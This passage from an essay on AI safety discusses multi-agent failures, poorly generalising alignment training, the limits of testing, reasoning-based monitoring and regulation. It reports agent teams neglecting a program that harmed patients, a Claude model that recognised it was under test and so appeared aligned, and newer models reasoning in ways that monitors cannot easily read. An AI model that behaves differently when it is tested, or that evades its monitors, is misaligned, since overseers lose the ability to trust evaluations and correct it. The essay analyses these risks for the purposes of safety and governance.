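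Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, people's tendency in groups to leave problems to others. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice that it was harming patients or try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage, though they explained the gap in the news job less well. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write a safety specification. All the models were Anthropic's, so teams built on other companies' models may behave differently.

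*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that work for different people and compete for something they share. Across 77 scenarios in four settings, it compared each team with a single coordinator that served everyone. In one setting, agents working for 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value, while separate agents achieved 30% if they could message one another and 7% if they couldn't. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

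But communication did not always help. In a simulated clinic, the agents had to find appointments for urgent patients and rebook the people they displaced. Opus 5 agents succeeded in 81% of cases without direct messages and in about 70% with them. Paliskara and colleagues then gave the messaging agents stricter instructions, such as booking the patient before ending the call, and their success rate rose to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%.

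The sepsis result looks like emergence, a regularity not visible in the individual parts, because a team of agents was much less careful than one of the same agents working alone. But an agent in a team also has a narrower assignment, and a single agent given the same instructions might have shown the same neglect. If so, the regularity was visible in the individual parts. The results also fall short of Krakauer and colleagues' fuller test, because nobody yet has a simple description of a team that predicts how large its gap will be on a new job.

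A smaller experiment gives a clearer case. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents each had to send a job to one of two services. Service A could complete six jobs and service B two. The agents saw a shared record that A was working again after an outage. If all nine sensibly chose A, they completed six jobs and left B idle. If each had chosen A with a probability of 0.81, they would have completed 7.29 on average. This waste arises only in a group, yet anyone who knows the two capacities can calculate it with elementary probability. So people can predict some emergent failures without a general theory of self-organisation.

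### Good behaviour in new situations

Developers use alignment training to make a model behave as they intend. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that this training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape the character of Anthropic's model Claude often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. What fails to generalise here is conduct rather than skill, so a theory that explained when training carries over to new situations would be directly useful for safety. Learning mechanics mostly predicts averages and does not yet provide such a theory.

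Lindsey's team studies what happens inside networks. It used to aim for a full understanding of their mechanisms, but now focuses on problems it can help with soon, such as finding the cause of unwanted behaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Lewis Smith and colleagues, describes a similar change at Google DeepMind in 2025. Both teams evidently think partial explanations are worth having even without a complete one.

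### Testing instead of theory

Engineers can reply that reliability comes from testing, backups and monitoring, as it does in medicine. Doctors gave patients aspirin for about 70 years before the pharmacologist John Vane explained in 1971 how it reduces pain and inflammation. They trusted it because they had seen its effects in many people. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls the lack of understanding of AI "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". That seems exaggerated given the history of aspirin, although a drug does far fewer things than a language model.

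Testing works well for failures that people can name and measure. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude ran its own experiments on ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery of the user. It tried training methods and measured the results, and for each kind of failure it found a method that improved models' scores on public tests without making them less capable.

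Rare failures are harder to test for. If a system fails with probability p, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. After 3,000 tests without a failure, one can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. A model that answers a million questions a day could still fail up to about 1,000 times a day. Drug trials have the same limitation, which is why doctors keep reporting side effects after a drug is on sale.

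The comparison with medicine is weaker for new kinds of failure. Experience with a drug accumulates because human bodies change little from one decade to the next, but developers replace their models every few months and have to test each new one again. Unlike a drug, a model may also recognise that it is being tested. According to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, one Claude model seemed to show no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, but it had recognised that they were tests. More testing of the same kind would only have increased confidence in a misleading result.

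Backups help if they fail independently. If two checkers each independently miss one error in 100, only one in 10,000 gets past both. But two copies of the same model will tend to miss the same errors, and if they miss exactly the same ones, the second copy adds nothing. Kolt and colleagues warn of the same problem on a larger scale, where a defect in one widely used model can appear in every product built on it.

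Monitoring can catch failures that nobody thought to test for. At present it relies heavily on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitors may increasingly have to examine the activity inside the network. Interpreting that activity requires some understanding of the particular network, but not laws that hold for all complex systems.

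### Governing what nobody can predict

Kolt and colleagues use complexity theory to guide action when good predictions aren't available. They are particularly concerned about failures that spread from one system to another, as when a power cut brings down the internet, which causes more power cuts. They want regulators to be able to act early and on a large scale, revise rules as conditions change, and set risk thresholds that suit complex systems. They argue that the case for strong action can weaken as information improves, because by then it may be too late. For example, closing borders does most good before an infection has spread.

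The argument for acting early is reasonable, but the comparison with epidemics makes early action look easier than it is. Epidemiologists can estimate from early cases how fast an infection is spreading, but regulators have no comparable measure for most AI failures. Some early interventions would therefore be mistakes, so it is even more important that regulators can reverse them.

Kolt and colleagues also criticise the European Union's AI Act for defining systemic risk in terms of effects that are actual or "reasonably foreseeable", since the worst failures of a complex system may be neither. Regulators can't require a company to test for a harm that nobody has imagined, but they can require general precautions, such as limiting a model's connections to power grids, financial markets and other systems through which a failure could spread.
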